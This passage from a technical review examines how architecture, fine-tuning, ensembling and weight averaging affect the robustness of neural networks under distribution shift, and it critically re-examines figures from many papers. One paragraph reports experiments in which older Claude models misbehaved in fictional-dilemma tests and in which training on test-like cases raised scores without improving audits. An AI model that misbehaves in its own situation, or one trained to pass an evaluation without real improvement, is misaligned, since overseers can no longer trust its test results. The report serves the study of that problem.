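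Ho and colleagues compare these ranges with the 1.9 points that a leading training method gained. This comparison favours architecture, because a range is the difference between the best and worst of 1,000 networks, while a method's gain is relative to a reasonable baseline. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a range of 4.9 points among 1,000 networks implies a standard deviation of less than one point. That is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.4 points that D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated images among 50 copies of a single architecture.

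Ho and colleagues extracted the 3,000 networks from three existing large networks, because training each one separately would have taken too much compute. Each smaller network kept the weights it inherited, so some differences between them may reflect how well the shared weights suited each design.

Networks with a larger embedding dimension, the number of values that represent each image patch, usually did better under shift. Depth had a small effect, and the number of attention heads had almost none. In one test, increasing the embedding dimension of a standard transformer from 768 to 840 raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.58% to 48.28%. A network with three times as many parameters scored 44.33%. However, the paper also reports 48.28% for a widened network of a different design, so one of the two scores may be a copying error.

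In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for architecture, concluding that "architectural inductive biases can outweigh data scale for OOD robustness". They replaced the transformers in CLIP with Mamba networks, which read the patches or words in sequence and keep a running summary instead of comparing every pair. Their model, CLIMP, was trained on 12 million captioned images and scored up to 49.8% on ImageNet-O, compared with 42.3% for a transformer-based CLIP trained on 167 times as many images.

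ImageNet-O is a poor test of that claim because it is designed for OOD detection. Its images show objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so none of them is correct and a good model should be unsure. Ho and colleagues therefore score models on ImageNet-O by how well they detect the unfamiliar images, and use accuracy for the other datasets. Shabtay and colleagues report accuracy for all the datasets, and it is unclear what higher accuracy on ImageNet-O means.

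ImageNet-O also accounts for most of CLIMP's advantage over transformers trained on the same data. Over five test sets, the better version of CLIMP averaged 35.2% and the best transformer 33.2%. The lead shrinks to about half a point without ImageNet-O, and the transformer is ahead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The comparison with the larger dataset is also uneven, because CLIMP's image network had already trained on ImageNet. Mamba may still be a good choice for large images, where CLIMP used less memory and kept more of its accuracy in matching images with captions.

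### How fine-tuning can damage good features

After choosing a pre-trained network, the developer has to choose how to fine-tune it. According to Fang and colleagues, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain how this can happen in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A new task usually needs a new last layer, or head, whose random initial weights produce large errors. The gradients from these errors also change the features below the head.

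A very small network shows the problem. It computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and its head multiplies the feature by v. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pre-training has already found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero. Full fine-tuning with a squared loss then goes as follows:

1. The new head starts at a random value, say v = 2, so the output is twice as large as it should be.
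2. The gradient for b₁ is proportional to the error multiplied by v. Both are large, so training reduces b₁ as well as v.
3. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is zero, so b₂ stays at 1.
4. The error reaches zero when v·b₁ = 1. If the steps are small, v² − b₁² stays at its initial value of 3, so training ends with v ≈ 1.82 and b₁ ≈ 0.55.

The network now computes x₁ + 1.82x₂. It is perfect on data like the fine-tuning set, so an ordinary test would not reveal the error, but it overestimates the effect of x₂ by 82%. In logistic regression, the unchanged weight preserved what the model had learned in pre-training. Here b₂ is unchanged too, but the head has adapted to a different b₁ and no longer matches b₂.

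Kumar and colleagues address this problem by fitting the head first, with the features frozen, and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, v falls from 2 to 1 while b₁ stays at 1. The error is then zero, so the second stage changes nothing. On real data, the head alone rarely fits perfectly, so fine-tuning still changes the features, but the errors that drive those changes are smaller.

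Kumar and colleagues found that, across ten datasets with distribution shifts, full fine-tuning scored 2 points higher in-distribution than fitting only a new head, but 7 points lower out-of-distribution. Fitting the head first and then fine-tuning everything beat full fine-tuning by 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution. Another remedy is to interpolate between the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights.

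The damage matters most when the pre-trained features already suit the test data and the shift is large. Yu and colleagues' results with ImageNet features illustrate the first condition. Updating the whole network did slightly worse than training only the last layer on OfficeHome, but far better on the PACS sketches, which those features suited poorly.

Frozen features can also fail badly. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) fitted new heads to CLIP's features on clean handwritten digits and tested them on digits with random noise. CLIP matched networks trained from scratch on clean digits, but with ResNet-50 it lost more than 40 points relative to those networks as noise increased. The likely reason is that such noise was rare in CLIP's training images. On rotated digits, CLIP was slightly worse than the networks trained from scratch at small and moderate angles but much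 better at large ones.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested head-first fine-tuning on altered ImageNet images. Like ordinary fine-tuning, it gave almost no effective robustness when the training data had a spurious tint or different class frequencies. This is expected from the mechanism, since a head fitted to biased data already relies on the shortcut before the features start to change. A developer with biased data also needs to correct the bias, for instance by fitting the head on group-balanced examples.

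### Fine-tuned language models

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking RL Evaluation*, 2025) studied how far the benefit extends beyond the training problems. They collected 44,785 reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics, and represented each as a vector so that problems with similar content lay close together. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster, then tested them on problems at five distances from it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same model without this training.

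| Model | Nearest problems | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that such training can harm performance on distant problems. However, each distance has only 80 test problems, so the losses at the farthest distance, a net three problems for the smaller model and two for the larger, could each be due to chance. The steady decline in both models is better evidence that the benefit shrinks with distance.

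An ordinary test set would not have shown this decline. On the MATH benchmark, the larger model scored 68.8% before training and 74.0% after, whether it trained on the benchmark's training problems or its test problems. Models trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones.

In another test, the researchers replaced a mathematical rule in each problem with an invented one, such as a different order of operations. The larger model's accuracy was 74.8% on standard problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. The comparison includes only models trained with reinforcement learning, so it does not show that this training caused the drop. Both models are also small and several generations old.

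Fine-tuning for good conduct can involve a much larger gap between training and test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. After a model was trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

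In image benchmarks such as PACS, the task and the set of labels stay the same while the pictures change from photographs to sketches. In the Claude experiments, the task changed from advising someone else to acting in the model's own situation. Worst-group accuracy and effective robustness do not apply directly here, because there is no defined list of groups or domains that such a model may encounter and no single correct label for its conduct. Once a model has been trained on cases similar to the original test, its score on that test resembles in-distribution accuracy, so a developer needs audits that differ from the training cases in both subject and form.

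## Averaging the predictions of several networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, whose predicted probabilities for each class are averaged. Rebalancing, augmentation and pre-training, by contrast, aim to improve a single network. The members of an ensemble usually share the same architecture, settings and training data, and differ only in the random seed. An ensemble needs no group labels, but ten members take ten times as much computation to train and run as one.

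### Why averaging reduces the loss

The Brier score measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. For each class it takes the difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), squares it and adds up the results, so lower is better. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use a simple identity for this score. For any one class, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their average prediction plus the variance of their predictions. Adding up over the classes gives

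ensemble's Brier score = members' average Brier score − variance of their predictions

Suppose there are two classes, and an ensemble's two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class. Their Brier scores are 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98, which average 0.50. The ensemble assigns the mean probability, 0.6, to the correct class and scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Each member's probabilities are 0.3 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.09 for each class and 0.18 in total, which is the difference between 0.50 and 0.32.

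The identity holds for every example, whatever distribution it comes from, so averaging also helps under a shift. But the gain is relative to the average member, and here the first member alone would have scored much better than the ensemble. The gain disappears if all the members make the same prediction, for instance because they share a shortcut.

Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, but averaging predictions does not guarantee this. For example, if there are two classes and three members assign probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 to the correct one, two of the members are right, but the average is 0.40, so the ensemble is wrong.

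### Larger gains on the worst classes

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, asked which classes benefit from this extra accuracy. They trained ensembles of 20 networks with identical settings on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For each architecture, they identified a single network's ten best and ten worst classes, then measured the ensemble's accuracy on the same classes. The table shows the results for two architectures on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The last column gives the share of the single network's errors that the ensemble removed.

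| Network | Classes | One network | Ensemble of 20 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ten worst | 26.2% | 38.7% | 17% |
| VGG16 | ten best | 89.2% | 90.3% | 10% |
| VGG16 | all | 60.4% | 67.0% | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | ten worst | 22.0% | 28.1% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | ten best | 86.2% | 87.4% | 9% |
| ResNet-50 | all | 55.0% | 60.4% | 12% |

With VGG16, the worst classes gained 12.5 points and the best classes only 1.1. Ko and colleagues conclude that fairness "naturally emerges" from ensembling. However, the best classes had only about 11 points left to gain. With VGG16, ensembling removed no larger a share of errors in the worst classes than in the average class, and with ResNet-50 it removed a smaller share.

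Ko and colleagues' choice of classes also exaggerates the contrast. Some classes are among a network's ten worst partly by chance, and another single network would probably do better on them. Part of the 12.5-point gain would therefore appear without any averaging. Comparing the ensemble with the average performance of its 20 members on these classes would remove this effect.

Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes kept rising well past that, in some cases towards 50 networks. The relative gain on the worst classes was also larger on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100 it reached 20% at the mildest corruption level and 40% at the most severe.

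On the CelebA hair-colour task, an ensemble of twenty ResNet-18 networks raised overall accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%, and accuracy on what the paper calls the protected gender attribute from 9.44% to 21.8%. The second result covers only blond men. A figure caption identifies the group, and 9.44% is 17 out of 180, which matches the roughly 180 blond men in the test set. The ensemble therefore classified about 39 of them correctly instead of 17, and still got 78% wrong. Last-layer retraining improved accuracy on this group far more in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, although their starting network was also much better.

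Ko and colleagues also report a gain on census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Among Native Americans who earned more than that, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, but the margin of error was 4.7 points. The published percentages are consistent with a group of only 19 people.

### Disagreement between members

Ko and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to disagreement between members, measured as the share of test images on which two members predict different classes. With ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, two members disagreed on 33% of images from the worst classes and 9% from the best. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40% and 8%. Across architectures, the correlation between disagreement and the gain in accuracy was at least 0.93.

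This fits the variance identity, but disagreement is high on the worst classes partly because the networks make more errors there. Two networks can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong. If each is right on 92% of the images in a class, they can disagree on at most 16% of them, and this limit is much higher for a class with many errors.

Ko and colleagues' results only partly support their inference that the members' poor results on the worst classes do "not stem from a systemic failure". If the members' errors were mostly independent, averaging 20 networks should remove most of them, yet the VGG16 ensemble still misclassified 61% of the images in the ten worst classes. The errors on blond men are a clearer case of a shared failure, since all 20 networks learned from the same skewed photographs. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 all lost about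 the same amount of accuracy on pixelated images, whatever their seed.

The order in which the networks saw the training images caused most of their disagreement. Changing only the initial weights or the random augmentations had little effect on how training progressed. In most comparisons, ensembles whose members differed only in image order had the smallest gap between the best and worst classes, even smaller than when all three varied.

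### Better for both groups, but not equally

*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, a later study by Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), seems to contradict Ko and colleagues. The researchers trained 1,000 networks of five architectures and combined them into ensembles of ten. Some networks learned to predict a person's age (under 40, or 40 and over), gender or race (white or non-white) from photographs in the FairFace dataset. The researchers tested these on FairFace and on UTKFace, a similar collection from other sources. Other networks predicted whether X-rays in the CheXpert dataset showed any sign of disease.

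For each pair of groups, such as men and women, they measured the gap in positive rate and the gap in true-positive rate. The positive rate is the share of a group that the model labels positive, correctly or not. The true-positive rate is the share of a group's actual positives that the model labels positive. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, when an ensemble of ten replaced a single ResNet-50. A plus sign in the last two columns means the gap widened.

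| Test data | Predicted label | Groups | Accuracy | Gap in positive rate | Gap in true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | age | men, women | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| FairFace | age | white, non-white | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| FairFace | gender | younger, older | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| UTKFace | age | men, women | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| UTKFace | race | younger, older | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
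| CheXpert | no disease found | younger, older | +0.5 (AUC) | +0.1 | +0.8 |

Across the 15 combinations of dataset, label and groups, the gap in positive rates widened in eight cases and the gap in true-positive rates in nine, though several of these changes were tiny. The gaps grew by at most about 2 points and shrank by less than 1. Yet predictions became significantly more accurate for both groups in every case, and neither group's true-positive rate fell significantly.

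These findings are compatible. If a hypothetical ensemble raises the true-positive rate from 80% to 85% in one group and from 60% to 62% in another, the worse-off group gains, but the gap grows from 20 points to 23. Ko and colleagues measured accuracy on classes chosen for being hard, where large gains are likely. Schweighofer and colleagues compared groups of people within the same task, where neither group necessarily has more room to improve. Both sets of results can be good news for a developer who cares about worst-group accuracy, but a wider gap is a problem for one who has to treat two groups alike.

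The gap in positive rates also doesn't measure error, and a more accurate model may have a wider gap. If 50% of the men and 30% of the women in a dataset are over 40, a classifier that predicts this perfectly has a gap of 20 points. The gap in true-positive rates does not have this problem. Schweighofer and colleagues report that label frequencies differ between groups in UTKFace and CheXpert but not in FairFace. This could explain some of the widening of the positive-rate gap on the first two datasets, but not the largest increase, which occurred on FairFace.

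They again attribute the uneven gains to disagreement between the networks, which they measure as the ensemble's log-likelihood minus the members' average log-likelihood. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, this is ln 0.6 − (ln 0.9 + ln 0.3)/2, or about 0.14. The gaps changed most in the tasks where this measure differed most between groups.

To test the explanation, they built a task of telling T-shirts from shirts in which every input contained two pictures. The two pictures were identical for one group and different pictures of the same kind of garment for the other, so members of the ensemble could learn to rely on different pictures in the second group. That group had the higher true-positive rate before ensembling, and it was the only one that ensembling helped. Overall accuracy rose from 89.4% to 92.4%, while the gap in true-positive rates grew from 8.0 to 13.3 percentage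 points. Members disagreed most on the group that already did better, whereas in Ko and colleagues' data they disagreed most where they did worst. Averaging can therefore narrow or widen a gap, depending on which group the members disagree on most.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Schweighofer and colleagues reduced the gaps without retraining any network by using Hardt post-processing, an established method that gives each group its own decision threshold. For example, a model might assign the positive label at a probability of 50% in one group and 42% in the other. The method chooses these thresholds on validation data to keep the gap below a target.

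In the FairFace age task, ensembling widened the gap between men's and women's positive rates from 17.3 to 19.4 points. New thresholds, set with the single networks' average gap as the target, reduced the gap to 17.6 points, and the ensemble's accuracy rose from 81.6% to 81.8%. A stricter target of 5 points also worked well in some tasks. In the FairFace gender task, it reduced the gap in positive rates between younger and older people from 14.2 to 5.5 points, while accuracy fell from 91.3% to 91.1%.

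Ensembles suit this method because their probabilities are better calibrated, meaning they match actual frequencies more closely. A single network tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1, and for some tasks any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 led to similar accuracy.

The thresholds worked less well after a shift. Those chosen on FairFace left a gap of 11.7 points in the same gender task on UTKFace, more than twice the target. When the original gap was below 5 points, the adjustment sometimes widened it. The thresholds also require each person's group label at prediction time, so a developer who chose an ensemble because it needs no group labels loses that advantage.

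### An ensemble or one larger network

An ensemble might be more accurate simply because it has more parameters. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and shifted versions of both. They used over 200 existing networks and also trained copies of 13 architectures, which they combined in groups of four. The ensembles followed the same line between ID and OOD performance as the single networks, and the coefficients of the two fitted lines differed by at most 1%. Ensembles therefore had no effective robustness. The result held when they mixed architectures and when they scored by log-loss or the Brier score instead of accuracy.

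In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set. One wider network matched both scores. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is automatic because both improvements are measured against a ResNet-18, but the improvements of two equally good ensembles were no more correlated.

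Abe and colleagues found only practical reasons to prefer an ensemble to a single network of the same quality. Training a larger network to match an ensemble can be difficult, whereas training the same network four times is simple and can run in parallel. The choice then depends on the compute available for training and for each prediction.

Abe and colleagues' conclusion may not extend to every shift, because they tested image datasets on which ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well. On Camelyon17, networks with the same ID accuracy differ widely in accuracy at the new hospital. Ensemble members could therefore disagree much more there, and averaging their predictions might improve accuracy more than ID accuracy suggests. Abe and colleagues also did not measure worst-group accuracy.

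Abe and colleagues also tested whether developers can use disagreement between ensemble members to detect unfamiliar data. Members disagreed more on OOD images than on ID images, but the amount of disagreement was almost the same for ID and OOD images on which the individual members were equally uncertain. Measuring disagreement therefore added little to what developers could already learn from a single network's uncertainty.

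### Unequal weights

If the members share a mistake, plain averaging keeps it. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, try to limit the damage by giving the members different weights. The developer sets an acceptable loss τ, and the method looks for the weights with the lowest fragility κ, the smallest number for which

loss on class mix q ≤ τ + κ · D(q, q_ref)

for every possible mix of classes q. Here q_ref is the mix in the reference data, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from it.

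Suppose that two classes make up 90% and 10% of the data, that an ensemble's losses on them are 0.1 and 0.6, and that τ is 0.2. If the classes become equally common, the loss is 0.35, which exceeds τ by 0.15, and D is 0.51, so κ must be at least 0.15 / 0.51, or 0.29. The required κ is largest, at 0.33, when the rare class makes up about 34% of the data. Giving more weight to members with a lower loss on the rare class would reduce the required κ, but would usually raise the loss on the common class.

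Cetinkaya and colleagues report better results than Group DRO and IRM on several text datasets, including CivilComments. However, their theory covers only changes in class proportions, so it does not address a shortcut that affects all classes equally. No set of weights can help on an example where every member prefers the same wrong class.

### Members trained to differ

Another response is to deliberately make the members disagree. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces only the last layer of one trained network with several new classifiers, fitted to validation data as in last-layer retraining.

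Each classifier has one prototype per class, a point in the space of features. It compares an image's features f(x) with the prototypes and gives a higher probability to a nearer class:

P(y | x) = exp(−D(f(x), p_y)) / Σ_k exp(−D(f(x), p_k))

where p_k is the prototype of class k and D is here a scaled distance, after all vectors have been given the same length. If an image is at a distance of 1 from the waterbird prototype and 2 from the landbird prototype, the probability of "waterbird" is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or 73%.

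The method trains 15 such classifiers one after another and averages their predictions. The classifiers differ because each trains on a new random subset of the validation data, with equal numbers from each class, and because a penalty discourages its prototypes from pointing in the same direction as earlier prototypes of the same class. The aim is for one waterbird prototype to end up near birds on water and another near birds on land.

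To and colleagues tested the method on nine of the twelve SubpopBench datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy. ERM is the same network with its ordinary last layer, trained for longer and with stronger augmentation than in SubpopBench. In the last column, the subsets contain equal numbers of examples from each group instead of each class.

| Dataset | ERM | Ensemble, balanced classes | Ensemble, balanced groups |
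|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 66.5% | 84.6% | 90.3% |
| CivilComments | 69.4% | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| MultiNLI | 66.5% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| MetaShift | 80.0% | 83.6% | 91.7% |
| CheXpert | 75.6% | 76.8% | 76.0% |
| ImageNetBG | 86.4% | 88.1% | – |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 50.0% | – |
| Living17 | 53.3% | 63.0% | – |

With balanced classes, the mean over the nine datasets rose from 67.7% to 75.6%. Nearly half of that increase comes from Waterbirds and CelebA. Group labels added nothing on Waterbirds, where class-balanced validation data are already group-balanced. The gain on NICO++ may be very small in practice, because its smallest test groups seem to contain only a few images, and one more correct answer in a group of six would account for the whole gain.

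A single classifier achieves much of the improvement. Averaged over four of the datasets, with and without group labels, 15 prototypes per class raised worst-group accuracy by 3.7% relative to one prototype, or about 3 points, and more than 15 brought no further gain. The rest of the roughly 11-point gain over ERM on these datasets comes from fitting a new classifier to balanced held-out data, as last-layer retraining also does, and from using prototypes. The measures that make the members differ still seem to help. When every classifier trained on the same subset, the benefit of adding more soon levelled off, and ensembles of ordinary linear layers did worse than prototypes.

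With group labels, the method scored at most 0.3 points higher than Rudner and colleagues' group-aware method on Waterbirds and CelebA, a difference too small to show that either is better. On MultiNLI, Group DRO scored higher (77.7%).

To and colleagues present the results with balanced classes as needing no group annotations. But they chose the hyperparameters and final models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels on datasets such as CelebA, and they describe no other selection rule for this setting. Using group labels this way may have had only a modest effect, because changing the two main hyperparameters moved the results by only 1 or 2 points on Waterbirds and MetaShift, though by more on Living17. A developer without group labels could tune the ensemble by worst-class accuracy instead, but these experiments do not show how well it would then perform.

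## Averaging the weights of several networks

An ensemble of ten networks has to run all ten for every prediction. Weight averaging combines the networks beforehand. It takes M networks with the same architecture, whose parameters are θ₁ to θ_M, and averages each parameter across them:

θ_avg = (θ₁ + … + θ_M) / M

The result is one network, which needs no more memory or computation per prediction than any of the originals.

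### When the average of two good networks is good

Two networks can compute the same function with very different parameters, and averaging those parameters may produce a network that computes something else. Suppose a network outputs v·b·x and the correct output is x. One copy has v = b = 1 and another has v = b = −1. Both are correct, but their average has v = b = 0 and always outputs zero. A third copy, with v = 1.1 and b = 0.9, is close to the first. Averaging the weights of those two gives v = 1.05 and b = 0.95, so the output is 0.9975x, almost the same as the average of their predictions, 0.995x. In general, the difference between averaging weights and averaging predictions shrinks with the square of the distance between the networks' weights.

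Averaging can also work over longer distances if accuracy stays high on the straight line between the networks. Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026), in *Self-Soupervision*, define this property, linear mode connectivity, by the condition

acc((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) ≥ (1 − λ) acc(θ_A) + λ acc(θ_B)

for every λ between 0 and 1, where acc is accuracy. In the known cases that they list, both networks start from the same parameters, although they may then train with different data orders, hyperparameters or even datasets.

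Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, averaged the weights of small language models that they had pre-trained separately. Averages of two and four models scored 35.4% and 34.7% on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 33%. Single models from their ensembles scored between 56% and 59%. They also continued training copies of an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. The average of eight copies scored 41.3% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.6% for an ensemble of the same copies and 35.8% for a single copy. The contrast supports the view that a shared starting point matters, although the mathematics benchmarks do not test a distribution shift.

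Averaging can fail even when the networks start from the same pre-trained weights. A high learning rate can move a network's weights too far for averaging to work, and an unusual training method may do the same. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests that its own method may take a network out of the low-loss region that the pre-trained network shares with most ordinary fine-tuned ones.

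### Averaging along one run

The simplest way to get networks that are close together is to take them from a single training run. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) introduced, works as follows:

1. Train the network normally for a while.
2. Continue with a learning-rate schedule that keeps the parameters moving.
3. Save the parameters at regular intervals and average the saved copies.

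The copies need not be good solutions themselves, because if they are scattered around the edge of a low-loss region, their average can lie nearer its centre. The 2018 paper reports better generalisation with almost no extra training compute.

*SWAD* (2021) adapted this method to domain shift. SWAD averages the parameters from every training step instead of occasional checkpoints, and uses the loss on validation data to decide when to start and stop averaging, so that the average leaves out the later, overfitted part of the run. This adds three hyperparameters. On five DomainBed datasets, SWAD's mean accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for the published ERM baseline and 64.6% for CORAL.

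Part of that 3.6-point lead came from a weak baseline. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) re-ran ERM with the milder hyperparameter range that SWAD had used, and ERM scored 64.6%. On DomainNet alone, ERM rose from 40.9% to 44.1%, which removes more than half of SWAD's lead there. In the same runs, a simpler method that averages all checkpoints from the 100th training step onwards scored 66.6%. About two points is therefore a fairer estimate of the gain from averaging along one run. That is still more than most invariance penalties achieved, and the averaging requires no extra training runs.

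### Averaging separate fine-tuning runs

Developers often fine-tune a pre-trained network many times with different hyperparameters, keep the best version and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, proposed averaging the versions' weights instead. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup starts with the version that has the highest validation accuracy, then tries adding each of the others in descending order of accuracy, keeping it only if the validation accuracy of the average does not fall.

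In the original experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times. The last column below is the mean accuracy on five shifted test sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best single model on ImageNet | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
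| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble of all models | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The greedy soup beat the best single model by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 points under distribution shift. The ensemble gained about as much but takes 72 times as much compute to run. The uniform soup scored slightly below the best single model on ImageNet but highest under shift.

Some of the soup's gain under shift reflects how the researchers chose the single model they compared it with. The two best models on ImageNet differ by only half a point on that benchmark but by four points on the shifted test sets, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which of them is more robust. Among 70 of these models that Wortsman and colleagues released, one scores 50.7% under shift, almost the same as the greedy soup. However, that model scores only 78.1% on ImageNet, and a developer would need labelled shifted data to find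 it but not to make the soup.

With a much larger network pre-trained on three billion images, the greedy soup reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, a record in 2022. But the best single model in the same search scored 90.78%, and under distribution shift the soup led by only 0.3 points (85.0% against 84.7%).

### Interpolating with the pre-trained network

Fine-tuning can damage features that the network needs on unfamiliar data. The original parameters still have those features, so another option is to average the network with its earlier self. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this method WiSE-FT. It requires a pre-trained model, such as CLIP, that can already do the task without fine-tuning. If θ₀ stands for the pre-trained parameters and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the new network has parameters

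θ_α = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The averaged network is the pre-trained one at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = 1. The researchers recommend α = 0.5 when there is no data for choosing α, because that value was close to the best in many of their experiments.

If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, interpolating the weights is the same as averaging the two networks' class scores, because the last layer is linear. In that case, WiSE-FT is an ensemble of two networks with different strengths. In the 2021 experiments, the largest CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 73.3% on the same five shifted test sets without fine-tuning. With a newly trained last layer, it scored 85.4% on ImageNet but only 71.8% under shift. WiSE-FT, applied after fine-tuning the whole network, raised accuracy under shift by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points.

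WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 also beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on WILDS satellite images, 6.2 on WILDS camera-trap photographs, about 2 on each of two new CIFAR-10 test sets, and 9.0 and 23.2 on two tests with video frames. It lost at most 0.3 points on data similar to the fine-tuning set. On ImageNet-Sketch, part of the gain may come from domain contamination, because interpolation can preserve what CLIP learned from drawings on the web.

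### Which errors averaging removes

Ramé and colleagues explain the benefits of weight averaging by splitting its expected error under squared loss into four parts:

expected error ≈ bias² + variance / M + covariance × (M − 1)/M + a locality term

Repeating the whole training procedure many times would produce many different networks. For a given input, the bias is the difference between the correct answer and these networks' average prediction. The variance measures how widely their predictions scatter around that average, and the covariance measures how much two networks tend to deviate from it in the same direction. These three terms also apply to an ensemble. The locality term covers the extra error from averaging weights instead of predictions, and it grows with the square of the distance between the networks.

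Suppose that on a new style of image the squared bias is 0.04, the variance 0.10 and the covariance 0.02. A single network has an expected error of 0.14. If the networks are close enough for the locality term to be negligible, averaging ten of them gives

0.04 + 0.10/10 + 0.02 × 9/10 = 0.068

which is less than half. Now suppose that a spurious correlation flips, and that all the networks rely on it. They agree on the wrong answer, so the squared bias might be 0.60, the variance 0.02 and the covariance 0.01. Averaging ten networks then reduces the error only from 0.62 to 0.611.

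The theory therefore predicts that averaging helps when the inputs change, because the training data constrain predictions less on unfamiliar inputs, so the predictions of separate networks vary more. For very wide networks whose training examples have little similarity to one another, Ramé and colleagues prove that this variance grows with a measure of the distance between the training and test inputs. But unfamiliar inputs can also increase the bias, as their formula allows. If every network has learned to recognise animals by their fur, for instance, all of them may misclassify the same line drawing, and averaging will not help.

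To reduce the covariance, Ramé and colleagues average networks from separate runs with different hyperparameters. Their method, diverse weight averaging (DiWA), is nearly the same as a model soup. The table gives mean accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets. In the last column, training began by fitting the new last layer with the features frozen, which keeps the networks closer together.

| Method | Ordinary start | Last layer fitted first |
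|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Average along one run | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Average of 20 runs | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Average of 60 runs | 67.1% | 68.0% |

Ramé and colleagues emphasise that the last figure is 1.1 points above SWAD's, but SWAD's was obtained without fitting the last layer first. Within each column, averaging 60 runs gained only 0.5 or 0.9 points over averaging along one run. That may be worthwhile for a developer who has already trained the networks in a hyperparameter search, but it is a small gain for dozens of new runs.

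The prediction about spurious correlations also held on Colored MNIST. In its hardest test domain, the correlation between colour and label is reversed from training, and a network that always follows colour scores 10%. ERM scored 10.3%, averaging weights along one run scored 10.0%, averaging the weights of 20 runs scored 10.6%, and an ensemble scored 9.9%. An ensemble has no locality term, so the failure cannot be due only to averaging networks whose weights were too far apart.

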